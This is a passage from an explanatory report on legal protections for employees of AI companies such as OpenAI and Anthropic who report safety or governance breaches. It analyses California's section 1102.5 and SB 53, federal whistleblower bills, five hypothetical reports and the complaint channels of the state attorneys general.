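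A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop an employee from making a report that section 1102.5 protects, and SB 53 expressly bars frontier developers from signing contracts that would. Federal law adds immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which at an AI company could include test results or details of a model's design. Under 18 U.S.C. section 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The official can be a state official, and the violation need not be of a statute or regulation, so a suspected breach of fiduciary duty should qualify. The immunity does not excuse hacking into files, and it may not defeat a claim based purely on a contract. It also does not clearly protect the employee's job, because section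 1102.5 has an exception for employers' actions against people who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, though SB 53's section does not. An employee can reduce the risk by describing the problem first and letting the attorney general demand the secret documents.

### Where federal legislation stands

Congress does not appear to have passed a whistleblower law for AI companies as of early December 2026. Existing federal laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

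The main proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. He introduced it with five cosponsors from both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). A matching House bill had received no vote by January 2026 (BillSponsor, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The separate bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

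Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims. It would cover contractors and former employees and provide double back pay. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but criticize its requirement that the company have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. An employer could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection.

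The bill would also do little for someone who wanted to report a breach of the 2025 conditions, because it covers violations of federal law but not state law. State attorneys general are also not among the officials who can receive a report, though Gitau and colleagues recommend adding them. An OpenAI employee might have federal protection for telling a member of Congress about a dangerous model, but not for telling Bonta about a missing notice.

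Other proposals could change California's protections. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks SB 53 is among the laws the draft would affect most (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Two of the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers and names SB 53 as a target of the act's pre-emption clause.

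California employees might still be protected if SB 53's duties were lost. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow a published safety framework, so breaking the framework would violate a federal statute, and section 1102.5 protects employees who report such violations. But employees might no longer be able to rely on SB 53 to report a danger that broke no law. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September.

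### Five possible reports

The table assumes that the employee works in California, has good evidence and reports only to a state official.

| What the employee reports | Law arguably broken | Official to tell | Likely protection | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a model after the SSC orders a halt | Unfair Competition Law; SB 53, if OpenAI's framework relies on the SSC | California's attorney general | Fairly good | Whether the release broke a statute as well as a contract |
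| The Foundation agrees to a change of control without 21 days' notice | Section 328 of title 11 of California's regulations; charity law | California's attorney general | Uncertain | Whether the regulation itself requires the notice |
| OpenAI's directors weigh revenue in a safety decision | The certificate; section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law | Delaware's attorney general | Weak | Whether Delaware law counts under section 1102.5 |
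| OpenAI publishes a false annual mission report | Unfair Competition Law; SB 53, if the false part concerns catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | Strong | Whether the report is false or merely optimistic |
| A PBC with no attorney-general agreement breaks its published safety policy | SB 53, if the policy is part of its required framework; otherwise the Unfair Competition Law | California's attorney general | Strong if SB 53 applies; otherwise uncertain | Whether the policy is part of the framework |

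The release against the SSC's orders is the most urgent of the five, and an employee could strengthen the report by describing the danger as well as the breach. If the committee halted the model because it could help someone build a biological weapon, a covered employee could report a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without identifying a broken law. The employee could not do this if the committee was worried about something less deadly, such as the model's effect on teenagers.

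Failing to give notice is the clearest breach of the agreement, but an employee's report of it is one of the harder ones to protect. In paragraph 20, the Foundation agreed to give notice "pursuant to" section 328, so the employee could argue that by not giving it, the Foundation failed to comply with a state regulation. OpenAI would say that the duty to notify comes from the agreement and that the regulation only governs how to file. If the change also disposed of substantially all the Foundation's assets, the employee could cite section 5913 of the Corporations Code, which requires 20 days' notice to the attorney general. But OpenAI could again argue that the section does not apply to a Delaware nonprofit.

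The employee in that case would probably work for the PBC, while the Foundation owed the notice. That difference should not matter, because a California appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that section 1102.5 also protects reports about violations by people other than the employer.

A report about what directors considered has the weakest protection, even though the mission-only clause is the most important safety term in OpenAI's certificate. Board minutes that could serve as evidence often include lawyers' advice, and section 1102.5 does not protect an employee from discipline for breaching lawyer-client confidentiality. The employee could describe the directors' discussion of revenue and leave out the legal advice. The employee's claim to protection would also be stronger if OpenAI had told the public that its directors ignored profit in safety decisions, because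 the employee could then report that statement as misleading under California law.

The mission report would be easier to prove false if it made a specific claim. If OpenAI wrote that it had monitored every test of its most capable models, and an employee had logs of unmonitored tests, a court could compare the claim with the logs. A statement that the company had "made great progress on safety" would be much harder to prove false. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

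Anthropic, for example, has both a voluntary safety policy and a separate statutory compliance framework. An employee who reported a breach of the compliance framework would have strong protection. If the company broke only a commitment in the voluntary policy, the employee would need to show that the public still had reason to believe the company was following it.

Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If the broken policy had also misled investors, an employee would be better protected by telling the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the act does not cover a report made only to a state official.

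### How each office takes complaints

People who think a business has misled them can complain to California's attorney general through an online form, according to the office's *Consumer Protection* (2026) page. Complaints about a charity go to the office's Registry of Charities and Fundraisers, which has its own form. A complaint about the false mission report would suit the consumer form, and one about the missing notice would suit the charity form, but an employee could submit either complaint on both.

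The whistleblower hotline accepts calls about any suspected violation of a statute or regulation. The law requires the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate authority, so hotline staff do not necessarily investigate complaints themselves. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for lacking anonymity and confidentiality requirements for outside reports. Section 1102.7 does require the state to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review.

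An employee who reports to the wrong office could lose protection. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells California's Office of Emergency Services about a violation of law. But to be protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, a covered employee must go to the attorney general or a federal authority, because SB 53 does not list the emergency office as a recipient of such reports.

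Delaware's Department of Justice takes complaints about businesses through its Consumer Protection Unit. It appears to have no dedicated channel for reports about the OpenAI conditions, and Delaware has no general charity registry like California's. An employee could write directly to the attorney general's office, which is already investigating OpenAI.

Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely, but the official may be unable to ask follow-up questions, and an employee whom the company later fires must connect the firing to the report. Section 1102.5 helps such an employee because it also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has made a report or may make one. An email in which a manager guesses who made the report could therefore be enough to support a claim, even if the attorney general never reveals the employee's name.
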